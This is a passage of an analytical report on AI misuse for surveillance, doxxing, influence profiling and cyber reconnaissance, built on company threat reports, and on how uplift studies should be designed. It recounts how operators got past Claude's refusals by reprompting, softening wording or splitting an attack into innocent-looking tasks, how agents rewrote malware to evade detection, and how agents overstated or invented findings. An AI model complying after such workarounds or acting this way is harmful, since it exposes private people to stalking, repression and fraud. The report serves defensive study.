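| Mali | Wrote software | Intercepted calls and messages, and state registries | The service deployed the platform |

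Claude clearly helped to gather information from the web in only one of these seven operations. In the others, the operators already had the data or could get it by other means, and they needed a way to read it all. This fits the argument that governments used to struggle to collect information and now struggle to analyse it. The experiments with research agents therefore tested something rather different from what most of these officials wanted. A ministry that keeps the address register has little use for an agent that can find a stranger's address, though such an agent could be very useful to a stalker.

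An Iran-linked group (GTG-30004) built an automated tool that was much closer to the agents in the experiments. It took an existing list of names and gathered open-source information on hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Anthropic says that Claude sped up the collection and the analysis. Another Iran-linked user (GTG-30005) compiled material for targeting American naval forces, including a roster of personnel taken from the captions of public military photographs. Hundreds of these captions combined may show who serves where, even though a single one is harmless.

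Outside researchers have little to add on what happened to the targets. Three members of the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on civil society, analysed the surveillance cases in October. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), every case in their commentary comes from Anthropic's report. The commentary therefore can't independently confirm the cases, but it is still useful for its analysis of what companies owe the targets.

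### Profiles inside influence campaigns

Several groups compiled profiles to help persuade or discredit people. The most intrusive case was a distributed operation (GTG-84006) that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition movement in exile, and to its political front. The operators scraped more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history.

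They also cloned the Telegram account of a real activist. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style and then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators analysed about 52,000 messages from these conversations and wrote psychological dossiers on dozens of people. This is one of the few cases with a confirmed harm, because the messages were private and the operators deceived real people. The danger could also outlast the campaign, since a file of government opponents sorted by city and arrest history would be valuable to the Iranian security services if they obtained it.

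Anthropic reported an operation (GTG-84002) that it attributes with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operation profiled prominent journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament, and prepared dossiers on United Nations experts who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan. Lobbyists also routinely keep files on legislators, much of whose work is rightly public. This case is worse because the operator hid behind a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. Anthropic could not confirm that the dossiers reached their intended readers.

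An inaccurate dossier can still be useful to the people who make it. A Turkish technology company sold an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia (GTG-84005), and its operators used Claude to build constituency profiles from census data and millions of voter records. They also produced intelligence-style dossiers with allegations against an opposition politician and civil society organisations. When Claude searched for evidence to support allegations against named people, it found none. Error rates from the experiments don't help in assessing this case, because the operators wanted false statements.

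A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic regularly updated files on opposition politicians (GTG-04001). The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

### Refusals that held and refusals that failed

Claude also refused some of the worst requests in the Syrian case, including covert interrogation and creating fake personas on a large scale. But it translated the recruitment messages and built the profiles, so the refusals limited the operation without stopping it.

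The safeguards worked less well in the Chinese police cases. Claude correctly refused the user at the police academy at first, but after further prompting it produced the guidance on the ten citizens. In another of those cases, it complied across many sessions without intervention. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" and says it is using the failures to develop new safeguards and train its models.

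Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but the safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. This is understandable, if not excusable, because software for opening a suspect's file needs much the same code as software for opening a dental patient's. The purpose is obvious when someone asks for a list of a woman's beliefs and relatives, but usually not when they ask for a fix to a search box.

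The Malaysian operators also met refusals, including after Claude identified one document as material for political defamation. They negotiated milder wording and kept building. A refusal delays a determined user, but someone with a contract to fulfil will generally take the extra time.

These cases probably make refusals look less effective than they are. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that investigators learn of suspicious users through detection tools, enforcement staff, partners and public sources. Someone who gave up after one refusal is unlikely to become a case study. A man looking for his former wife may be far easier to discourage than a police bureau with a daily deadline. But the report also leaves out anyone Claude helped without anybody noticing.

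### What OpenAI has seen

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has described similar users since early 2025. That February, it reported on a Chinese tool for gathering real-time data on anti-Chinese posts, and named the tool Peer Review. The developers had built it on Llama, an open model from Meta. According to GZERO Media, OpenAI discovered the tool because the developers used OpenAI's products to debug their code.

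In October 2025, OpenAI described users linked to Chinese government entities who wanted help with "development, profiling, and bureaucratic functions" (IT Brew, 2025). Some were working on ways to analyse large sets of posts from Chinese and Western social media. OpenAI found that these users typically asked for help designing a monitoring tool or writing promotional material about it, and did not ask ChatGPT to do the monitoring. One of them wanted project plans for a social media listening tool, supposedly for a government client. The model did not collect or process any information about the eventual targets. OpenAI called its evidence a limited snapshot.

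*From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that in the February 2026 cases, OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. It also describes a small set of accounts, probably originating in China, whose users asked for information about people in the United States, online forums and the locations of federal buildings, and for advice on face-swapping software. Asking a chatbot about a named person is at least an attempt to collect information, but the answers may have contained nothing the user could not have found with a search engine.

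One user's activity led OpenAI to a much larger campaign against critics of the Chinese government abroad. NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help* reports that the campaign included efforts to impersonate American immigration officials. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, called this kind of repression "industrialized". NTD was founded by Falun Gong practitioners and is not neutral about Beijing, but Nimmo made the remark at a press briefing. OpenAI's main report from that month, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers such cases alongside romance scams and a Russian content farm.

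In June 2026 OpenAI banned more accounts that probably originated in China. The users mainly wrote comments and drew cartoons against American technology policy, but they also wanted help designing social media monitoring systems and editing work reports, according to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026).

The OpenAI users described in these reports mostly planned monitoring tools in 2025, while several of the Anthropic users ran them every day in 2026. People may have moved from planning these tools to using them routinely as models became better at long tasks. The comparison can't establish this, because the companies have different products and customers and each chooses its own examples. OpenAI was also still finding people at the design stage in June 2026.

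Both companies see only part of any operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes cases in which people increasingly combined several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that they typically use AI alongside older tools such as websites and social media accounts. If a user collects data with a scraper, processes it with a Chinese model and uses ChatGPT only to correct the final English, OpenAI sees only the request to correct grammar.

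Anthropic accidentally saw some of this hidden part. According to CyberScoop's report on Anthropic's findings, the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. The forwarded material included surveillance footage of a person under observation, sent by a user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. That user had apparently chosen a Chinese service, so an American company would not normally have seen the footage. If officials in China do most of this work on Chinese models, the American reports may mainly cover those who wanted something that Chinese models did less well.

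### Doxxing and harassment by private people

In *Doxxing Safety Pt I*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Barnett (2026) defines doxxing as deliberately disclosing personal information to bully, harass or intimidate someone, or to set off a chain of harms. Barnett notes that doxxing is hard to guard against because doxxers can often use legal and accessible means.

In the clearest confirmed case in Anthropic's report, a single French-speaking hacktivist built a search engine for doxxing people associated with a political movement (GTG-50029). It combined tens of millions of rows from earlier breaches, including health identifiers and justice records, with data the hacktivist had stolen from political organisations. The hacktivist published it on the dark web, where visitors could look people up by name. Much of the older data was already in circulation, but it was hard to use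 until someone wrote software to clean and match it, which one person could do with AI.

In August 2026, Antipov reported on SecurityLab that members of an anonymous imageboard known for organised harassment had built several AI doxxing tools that assemble a dossier within minutes. According to the headline, mass harassment no longer required OSINT skills, since typing in a name was enough. The findings came from Open Measures, a company that monitors fringe websites, which published them in July and summarised them two months later in *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms*.

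The original source supports the core of the story. Members of the forum had developed several tools since October 2025, at least three according to Antipov. The developers connected existing language models to databases of breached accounts rather than training a new model. They tried the tools on real targets and improved them with suggestions from other members. Open Measures found finished reports on at least four private people.

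Other parts of the story are less well supported. The most alarming claim about one tool, that it was "fully autonomous", came from its creator. Antipov concluded from mentions on another forum and in a chat channel that the technology had already spread. Open Measures was more cautious in September, writing that the tools were beginning to spread but that AI doxxing remained largely limited to the original forum. Open Measures sells monitoring of that forum to corporate security teams, so it has a commercial reason to present the threat as serious, though that is no reason to doubt the four reports.

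The confirmed harm is similarly limited. Open Measures saw forum members combine old fragments of data to identify and attack new targets, but its summary doesn't show that they used the AI tools to do it. People on this forum were harassing strangers long before they had language models. The tools probably let more of them take part, since searching breached data used to require some skill and patience, but nobody has measured how many more.

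Members of the forum warned one another that the models mix up people and invent details. Antipov points out that a wrong dossier can still start a harassment campaign against someone uninvolved, and that a correct address exposes a person to threats and to false emergency calls that send armed police to the door. Harassers have little reason to check whether a dossier is accurate, because they want a target and a stranger with the same name will do almost as well.

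Someone with a grudge may not need a special tool to find a person's home address. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), written for EPIC, describes a test in which the technology site Futurism asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, about 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least ten of them, with very little resistance. The sample was small, and even if it had been random, the true rate could lie between about 17% and 47%.

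Even the lower figure is bad news for Ana Verhoeven, because the testers asked an ordinary consumer product where people live, which is what her former partner wants to know about her. Sherman blames data brokers for supplying the data, so someone could have bought many of the same addresses before. But a chatbot answers directly, whereas people-search site users have to pay and then sort through a list of namesakes.

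Much less has been published about actual victims than about tests and tools. In November 2026 Matias (2026), a researcher who studies online communities, asked on social media for examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation, and whether anyone was collecting them. He expected such harassment to become more common, some of it directed by people and some of it unintentional. His one example was a blog post titled "An AI agent published a hit piece on me". The blogger knew that an agent was involved, but a woman whose former partner turns up at her door has no way of telling whether he found her through a chatbot, a data broker or a local newsletter.

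## Reconnaissance for intrusion and fraud

Criminals and spies who break into computers want files on people only as preparation, whereas most of the officials in the surveillance cases wanted them for their own sake. Security specialists use the term reconnaissance for the stage of an attack in which the attacker learns about the target before acting. Agents clearly reduce the work involved. Whether that leads to many more successful attacks depends on whether attackers used to fail for lack of information or for other reasons.

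### Learning about people and learning about systems

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, maintains a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as getting into a network, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for attacks on organisations' computers, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Reconnaissance is the earliest tactic. Later ones include gaining access, stealing passwords, moving from one machine to others (lateral movement) and copying data out (exfiltration).

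The catalogue separates information about people and their organisation from information about systems. The first kind includes employees' names, email addresses and roles, and the organisation's suppliers and working hours. The second includes its networks, software and security equipment. Suppose a criminal wants money from the clinic where Ana Verhoeven works. He could find out who pays its bills and which suppliers it uses and send a convincing false invoice. Or he could find out that its booking software is out of date and break in without deceiving anyone.

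The clinic can update its software in an evening, but it can't make its suppliers or its manager's name secret again. It is also more likely to notice someone researching its systems than someone researching its staff, because probing a computer sends traffic to it, while a criminal who reads the staff page looks like any other visitor. Open-source intelligence is only part of reconnaissance, which MITRE lists as also including buying data on criminal markets and tricking employees into giving information away.

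In March 2026, MITRE added the use of public AI services as a separate reconnaissance technique. *Query Public AI Services* (2026) describes attackers who use language models to choose targets, study an organisation's staff and business relationships, find contact details, or collect embarrassing information for extortion. Targets can't see most of this activity, so MITRE advises defenders to concentrate on later stages of an attack. Its examples are APT42, an Iranian group that searched for official email addresses and researched its targets' possible business partners, and Kimsuky, a North Korean group that looked for think tanks, government bodies and experts to approach.

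Google and Microsoft have reported similar behaviour. In February 2024, Microsoft described the use of language models by Kimsuky, which it calls Emerald Sleet. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google reported that APT42 had used its Gemini models to research defence experts and organisations. Google concluded that state-backed groups were working faster but had not yet developed new capabilities. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a North Korean group whose members pose as recruiters and used Gemini to look up technical jobs and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies. Real recruiters look up the same information, so a provider would struggle to recognise the group from these questions alone.

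Agents can also move from looking for information to attacking a system without a criminal telling them to. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents doing ordinary data searches tried three times to break into public data providers, apparently without success.

### Extortion and stolen browsing histories

In mid-2025 a single criminal used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) says the attacks potentially affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Ransom demands generally ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

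Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems around the world for weaknesses, and the criminal chose his victims largely from the results rather than from a list of rich targets. He learned about them in detail only after breaking in, when Claude read their stolen accounts, suggested how much each could pay and wrote threats to match. One proposed option was to blackmail individuals named in the files, such as donors. An agent searching the open web would have contributed little, because the criminal first needed a way in and then had far better information than any public source could have given him.

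Another case in the same report involved profiling individuals, again from stolen data. Some malware copies saved passwords and browsing records from infected computers, and criminals trade the resulting files, known as stealer logs. A user of a Russian-language hacking forum showed other members how he had used Claude to sort the websites in these logs into categories, rank each victim's interests and build a profile of their behaviour. Such a profile could help a fraudster choose whom to approach and what story to tell them. But the forum post was a demonstration, and Anthropic does not report any fraud that resulted from it.

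A browsing history also reveals more than a dossier from open sources. If Ana's computer were infected, the log might show her bank, her doctor and the support forum where she posts under an invented name. A criminal could then connect her with the forum account without any of the matching methods researchers have tested. In both cases, the AI reduced the work of reading stolen material, much as it did for the security agencies that already held their data.

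### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a fuller account of an agent doing reconnaissance. The company detected the operation, which it calls GTG-1002, in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Human operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude then examined the targets' systems in parallel, looked for weaknesses and tried to exploit them. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

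The operators pretended to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate by itself. According to Anthropic, Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes, or about 1% to 14% of the total time, reviewing the results and approving the next step.

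That percentage doesn't measure how much each decision mattered. Choosing a ministry as a target may take a minute, and building the software that directs the agents may take weeks before the measured period begins. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that security specialists thought Anthropic had probably exaggerated the AI's autonomy and played down the human role. *Anthropic Report Contrasts AI Fears to New AI Efficiencies*, from the security software company Splunk, compares the model to a "junior operator" in an existing automated system. This comparison is compatible with Anthropic's figures, since a junior operator may work most of the hours but make few of the decisions.

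MITRE has since added the campaign to its catalogue, using Anthropic's name for it and repeating the company's main findings. The entry helps defenders compare attacks, but it does not independently confirm those findings.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators lost time because they had to check everything it reported. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

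Errors of this kind are easier to catch than errors in a dossier. An attacker can try a password and know in seconds whether it works. If an agent wrongly identifies a manager as the person who approves payments, his only clue may be that she doesn't answer his message, which could also mean that she was on holiday or saw through it. An attacker who breaks into systems can therefore automate much of the checking, and he gains more from a fast but unreliable agent than one who deceives people. Models have also improved considerably since the campaign, so its error rate is little guide to those of models in late 2026.

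### Target lists in a Russian operation

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an espionage operation, GTG-20006, in which AI helped research both people and systems. The company's evidence agrees with public reports that link the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with Russian intelligence. Its targets included more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Many were government bodies or makers of military drones.

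The operator used AI to identify the targets' email and remote-access systems, and to gather public information for lists of people to target with fraudulent messages. Other automated workflows prepared the supporting websites, sent the messages and watched for victims who responded. When security software detected the operator's malware, agents rewrote it until it evaded detection. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the workflows.

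The operator took email records from at least eight organisations and copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. But Anthropic doesn't say how many people were on the target lists, what share of them fell for a message, or how many of them the operator could have found without AI. Ministries and embassies publish many of their officials' names, and an intelligence service presumably had its own lists. The target lists may only have saved a few analysts some tedious work, or they may have included victims the service would otherwise have missed.

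Other parts of the case suggest that knowing whom to target was not enough. The operator broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, redirected guests' traffic and tried to infect their devices. Guest records and data from those devices then helped to select people connected with Ukraine for further attacks. An attacker who could reach a drone manufacturer's engineer with only her name and employer would have had little reason to go through her hotel.

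### Eight hundred and thirty-two banned accounts

Individual cases can't establish which stages of an attack AI helps with most often. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts in that period, but the researchers kept only those with enough detail to compare with the ATT&CK catalogue. They summarised what each user had done and matched the summaries to the catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations.

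The most common activity was writing malware, which 560 of the users (67%) did. Disguising malicious files came next, at 65%, and about 55% of users tried to disable or evade security tools. Only 54 users (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement. Four late-stage tactics (lateral movement, gaining higher privileges, exfiltration, and damaging or disrupting systems) together made up 8.7% of all observations.

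Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use AI more in the early stages of an attack than in the late ones. The early activity is mostly preparing tools, and they give no figure for reconnaissance. The fourth most common family of techniques, disabling defences, appeared in 54.9% of accounts, and no reconnaissance technique ranked above it. So at most about 55% of accounts used Claude for any single kind of reconnaissance, and the true share could be far lower.

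The selection also makes reconnaissance look rarer than it may be. A user who asks Claude to write malware is more likely to attract attention than one who asks who manages a company's finances. Someone who did the research with a search engine and used Claude only for the malware would not be counted under reconnaissance either. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* that nobody has a comparable view of attackers who run open models on their own machines. These researchers work for Vectra, which sells tools that detect intruders inside a network, but the gap in the data is real.

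The study's most quoted result is a rise in risk. In the first six months, 33% of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher, and in the next six months 56% did. The score is a sum:

risk score = threat (0 to 35) + vulnerability (0 to 35) + impact (0 to 30)

Threat covers the user's intentions, skill and attempts to avoid detection. Vulnerability covers how much the model could help with the requested harm, and tools that can act by themselves score higher. Impact covers the actual or possible consequences. Claude grades the user's technical skill, and automated classifiers and human investigators supply other parts of the score.

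A traditional risk formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, to notice a dangerous user before there is a victim. If someone scores 30 for threat and 25 for vulnerability but investigators find no sign of impact, the sum is 55, while the product is zero. The researchers accept that the score therefore measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

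The rise from 33% to 56% may reflect a fairly small change in the typical account. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about six points would produce it, because many accounts would lie close to the threshold. Verizon, an American telecoms company that publishes a yearly analysis of data breaches, used Anthropic's data on 793 accounts from 11 of the same months. Fewer than 1% of them were rated high or critical risk, according to jcmunera.pages.dev's *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), a security practitioner's summary. That is at most seven accounts, so almost all the growth was from low risk to medium.

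Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed, but they think behaviour changed too, because more users wanted help with work inside a victim's network in the second half of the year. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the use of AI to find accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing (fraudulent messages that try to get a password or install malware) fell by 8.6%. The company interprets this as a shift towards later stages of an attack. The shift is modest, and the longer study describes the overall concentration on early stages as stable throughout the year.

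The 54 users who attempted lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. The number of techniques a user employed was a poor guide to risk. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while some low-risk users employed more. That group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another. The number of techniques also varied little with skill, averaging about 16 for the least skilled users and about 20 for the most skilled.

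Most of the help was with familiar methods. In Verizon's analysis, the median technique already appeared in 55 known pieces of malware, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly automating attacks that defenders already knew how to detect, but warned that this conclusion might soon be out of date, as CGTN (2026) reports. The accounts in both analyses predate the strongest models of late 2026.

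### Trials of personalised phishing

Spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its recipient, is the part of an attack where research on a person should help most. Fred Heiding and colleagues tested this on 101 participants, divided into four groups, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click the link. The rate was 54% both for emails written by human experts and for emails from an AI system that researched each person on the web and wrote the message without human help. When a person helped the AI, the rate was 56%. The system's research was accurate and useful for 88% of the participants and wrong for 4%.

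If the groups were equal in size, each had about 25 people, so a rate of 54% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The gap between personalised and generic emails is unlikely to be due to chance. The tie between the AI and the experts is much weaker evidence, because a difference of 15 or 20 points could easily have gone undetected.

The experiment also can't show how much of the gap came from researching the recipients, because the generic emails differed from the others in subject and writing as well as in personal detail. A fifth group that received equally well-written emails with no personal details would have separated the two effects. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) gives the same rates of 54% and 12%, but they appear to come from this experiment rather than a second one.

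In 2025 Reuters and Heiding tested emails that ordinary chatbots had written for older people in general. About 11% of the 108 volunteers clicked, close to the 12% for generic emails in the earlier trial. This fits the idea that good writing alone isn't enough, but the volunteers were much older than in that trial and the test had no control group, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, has run larger comparisons on its customers' employees. Its AI agent was 31% less effective than its human specialists in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. Fewer than 5% of recipients clicked in either group, about a tenth of the rate for personalised emails in Heiding's experiment. Employees who get regular test emails are probably warier than volunteers in a study. According to a summary of Verizon's 2026 findings by jcmunera.pages.dev, the median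 click rate in simulations was 40% higher for calls and text messages than for email, so email trials may understate what a fraudster can achieve with the same research.

How much a higher click rate is worth depends on whether the attacker needs a particular person. Suppose he wants access to a company through any one of ten employees. If each has an independent 12% chance of clicking on a generic email, the chance that at least one does is

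1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72%

If each personalised email has a 54% chance of being clicked, an attacker who emails ten employees has a more than 99.9% chance of getting at least one click. Research raises that overall chance by a factor of only about 1.4, although it makes each email four and a half times as effective. If generic emails have a 3% click rate, which may be more realistic in a trained workplace, the chance with ten employees is only 26%, so research can increase it more. Research helps most when the attacker needs one particular person to click, such as the official who holds a certain file, because he then gets the full improvement in the click rate.

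A click also does not always lead to theft. The victim may close the page, the company may require a second proof of identity, or the account may contain nothing useful. None of these trials measured how often a click would have led to stolen data or money.

### Whether target research is the bottleneck

Huq and Sancho write that reconnaissance "is no longer a bottleneck for targeted attacks". One researcher at their company spent a little over a day building a prototype that takes less than half an hour to profile a company's leadership team and prepare tailored messages. They don't report testing the messages on recipients. The prototype is good evidence that such material has become easy to produce, but it can't show that more attacks would succeed, because that depends on what was limiting attackers before.

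The table shows Verizon's 2026 figures on how breaches begin, taken from Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) and jcmunera.pages.dev. The last column is a judgement about how much research on individuals would help an attacker.

| How the attacker got in | Share of breaches | Value of research on individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Using a flaw in software | 31% | Low |
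| Phishing | 16% | High if tailored, low if sent in bulk |
| Stolen passwords and other credentials | 13% | Usually low, since criminals can buy them |
| Pretexting (winning trust with an invented story) | 6% | High |

Phishing and pretexting together account for 22% of breaches. If cheaper research doubled the number of breaches that begin in these two ways and changed nothing else, total breaches would rise by 22%, which is serious but much less than you might expect from the 18-fold fall in the cost of answering questions about a person. But pretexting's 6% share may be low because it used to take so much preparation, in which case it is the method most likely to grow. For example, a caller who persuades a help desk to reset an employee's login has to sound like that employee, and a good profile makes this easier.

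Many criminals do little research on individuals before they attack. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic describes suspected members of ShinyHunters, a loose criminal group that steals data and demands payment. One of them ran an automated search of 1.8 million phone apps for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside by mistake. A second automated search got him stolen access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Most of his confirmed breaches began with credentials from these two searches. In another case, a break-in at a software provider exposed data from about 200 of its customers. The attackers learned who many of their victims were only after they had the data.

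Criminals can also buy access. Security Point Break (2026) notes that some ransomware groups, which lock up or steal data for ransom, rely on brokers who sell entry to already breached networks. Among ransomware victims whose credentials had leaked before the attack, half had a leak in the preceding 95 days. A dossier on a company's finance director saves these groups very little work.

Breaking into computer systems is also becoming easier. In 2025, organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix software flaws that attackers were known to be using, up from 32 the year before. According to CyberScoop, a Chinese-speaking group that included university students ran an automated workflow that used Claude to find more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. If AI makes it easier to find flaws as quickly as it makes it easier to profile people, attackers have no special reason to switch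 from exploiting flaws to deceiving people, and they may do more of both.

Attackers often receive no money even after a successful break-in. Verizon found that 69% of ransomware victims did not pay, and that the median payment was $139,875, down from $150,000 a year earlier. If the 17 organisations in the 2025 extortion case paid at the same rate, about five of them would have paid. Better knowledge of a victim's finances may raise that number, but the attacker gets this knowledge from stolen accounts. Organisations with good backups have less reason to pay, however well the attacker understands them.

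Statistics on company breaches leave out most fraud against individuals. A fraudster who persuades someone to send money needs no software flaw, but he has to find a suitable person, gain her trust and move the money before her bank stops it. AI already helps with the stages after research. Anthropic's 2025 report describes two services that did not depend on dossiers about the victims. One was a Telegram service for romance scammers, with more than 10,000 monthly users, that used Claude and other models to write emotionally convincing replies. The other was a shop for stolen payment cards whose operator used Claude to improve the software that checked whether the cards still worked.

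The need for research probably limited tailored fraud against people of moderate means, who were rarely worth a detective's fee. Spies, by contrast, often need one particular official and can't settle for an easier victim, so they have always paid for research and would continue to without AI. The Russian operator's detour through hotel Wi-Fi suggests that they now spend more of their effort on gaining access.

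## What uplift studies can and cannot show

A spy who has always paid for research gains something from an agent, but less than a beginner who could not have done the research at all. Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than with the best alternative available without it. It is a difference between two results for the same actor and the same task:

uplift = result with AI − result with the best alternative

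"Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes 33 rules for uplift studies, points out that leading organisations contradict one another. The research institute RAND counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI. The British government's AI institute looks at what bad actors could do in the real world. OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, has meant the improvement from one version of a model to the next. Anthropic means the extra harm that people do with AI, which it judges by speed, scale and depth. A recruiter who screens applicants twice as fast with AI shows uplift by RAND's definition but not necessarily by Anthropic's.

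### Four searches for one address

Suppose an agent costs $16 per search and four parties want the current home address of a private person who moved last year. All the success rates in this table are invented.

| Who is looking | Success without the agent | Success with the agent | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice with a search engine | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| A novice with a people-search subscription | 45% | 65% | 20 points |
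| A client who hires an investigator | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| A state service with the national address register | 98% | 98% | None |

The agent is the same in every row, but depending on the row, a journalist could truthfully write that it makes finding someone six times as likely or that it makes no difference. Researchers who gave their comparison group only a search engine would attribute a 50-point gain to AI, although a cheap subscription would have provided 35 of those points.

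The best alternative also has to be one the actor would really use. Ana Verhoeven's former partner belongs in the top row if he has never heard of people-search sites, and in the row below if he has.

The ranking changes if the client has a list of names and $1,000 to spend. He can pay for three or four investigations at $284 each, the average fee in the study by Paleka and colleagues, and expect about 2.5 addresses. For the same money, the agent alone would find about 37 at a 60% success rate. That is 15 times as many, whereas the client gained only five points on a single search. The state service still gains nothing, because it has the register, but it might gain a great deal if it had to read everything the people at those addresses had posted. Outsiders can't put real numbers in the state service's row, because intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely in secret, as Privacy International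 found.

### When everyone already uses AI

People who work without AI are getting hard to find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now include AI features, which can help a comparison group that is supposed to work without AI. Participants may also use a chatbot at home. In BECID's *AI and OSINT Tool Use Among Journalists*, reporters describe AI as an everyday assistant, used alongside reverse image search and public registries. Paleka and colleagues also let their hired investigators use AI services. This makes the investigators a realistic alternative for a client in 2026, but the comparison can't isolate what AI adds to a human investigator's work.

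Some people refuse to go back to working without AI. *Cyborg evals*, an essay on a discussion forum, cites a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In the survey, 30% to 50% of software developers said they had held back some tasks from an experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. The essay proposes comparing users of current models with users of the next generation.

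Comparing a new model with existing ones suits a company deciding whether to release it, since users could otherwise turn to an existing model. The same comparison would mislead a parliament that wants to know what agents have done to privacy. If four successive models each raised a novice's success rate by 10 points, the rate would triple from 20% to 60%, but each comparison would measure only a 10-point increase.

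### What a sound trial would need

There appears to be no published randomised trial comparing people who investigate others with AI and people who do so without it. Randomisation matters because people who choose to use AI probably differ from people who don't, for instance in technical skill. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in their results to the AI.

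The three main studies of profiling and deanonymization have some of the other ingredients of a sound trial.

| Ingredient | Paleka and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Lermen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People randomly assigned to work with or without AI | No | No | No |
| Human comparison | Three professionals | Experts | None, only an estimate of hours |
| Real targets who consented | Seven volunteers | 30 researchers | No, public accounts and published interviews |
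| Limits on time or money | About four hours for people, a set budget for the agent | Time recorded | Cost recorded for the agent |
| Verified answers | Yes | Yes | Yes for forum accounts, by judgement for interviews |
| Measure of harm | Volunteers' own ratings, in a separate exercise | Sensitivity of the facts found | None |

Chen and colleagues picked their targets at random from a list of first authors at a computer science conference, which is not the same as randomly assigning investigators. They deliberately used researchers as a worst case. None of the three studies tested a novice.

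*Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, which tests an agent that profiles scholars, comes closest to the missing comparison. But the person searching alone and the person using a chat assistant looked for different scholars, so one set of scholars may have been easier to find. The evaluators also counted a page as missed only if another search had found it, so they left out pages that every search missed. In a better design, people with and without AI would investigate the same volunteers, who would supply the right answers beforehand.

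How many people a trial needs depends heavily on the baseline. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a strict threshold for new claims: a result that chance alone would produce less than once in 200 trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at that threshold, the number of people in each group is roughly

n = 13.3 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, and each person makes one search. For the invented rates above, a trial against the search engine needs about 18 people per group. Against the people-search subscription it needs about 160, and against the investigator about 2,100. The least realistic baseline is therefore the cheapest to test and gives the most impressive result, which is a reason to check the comparison group before the headline number.

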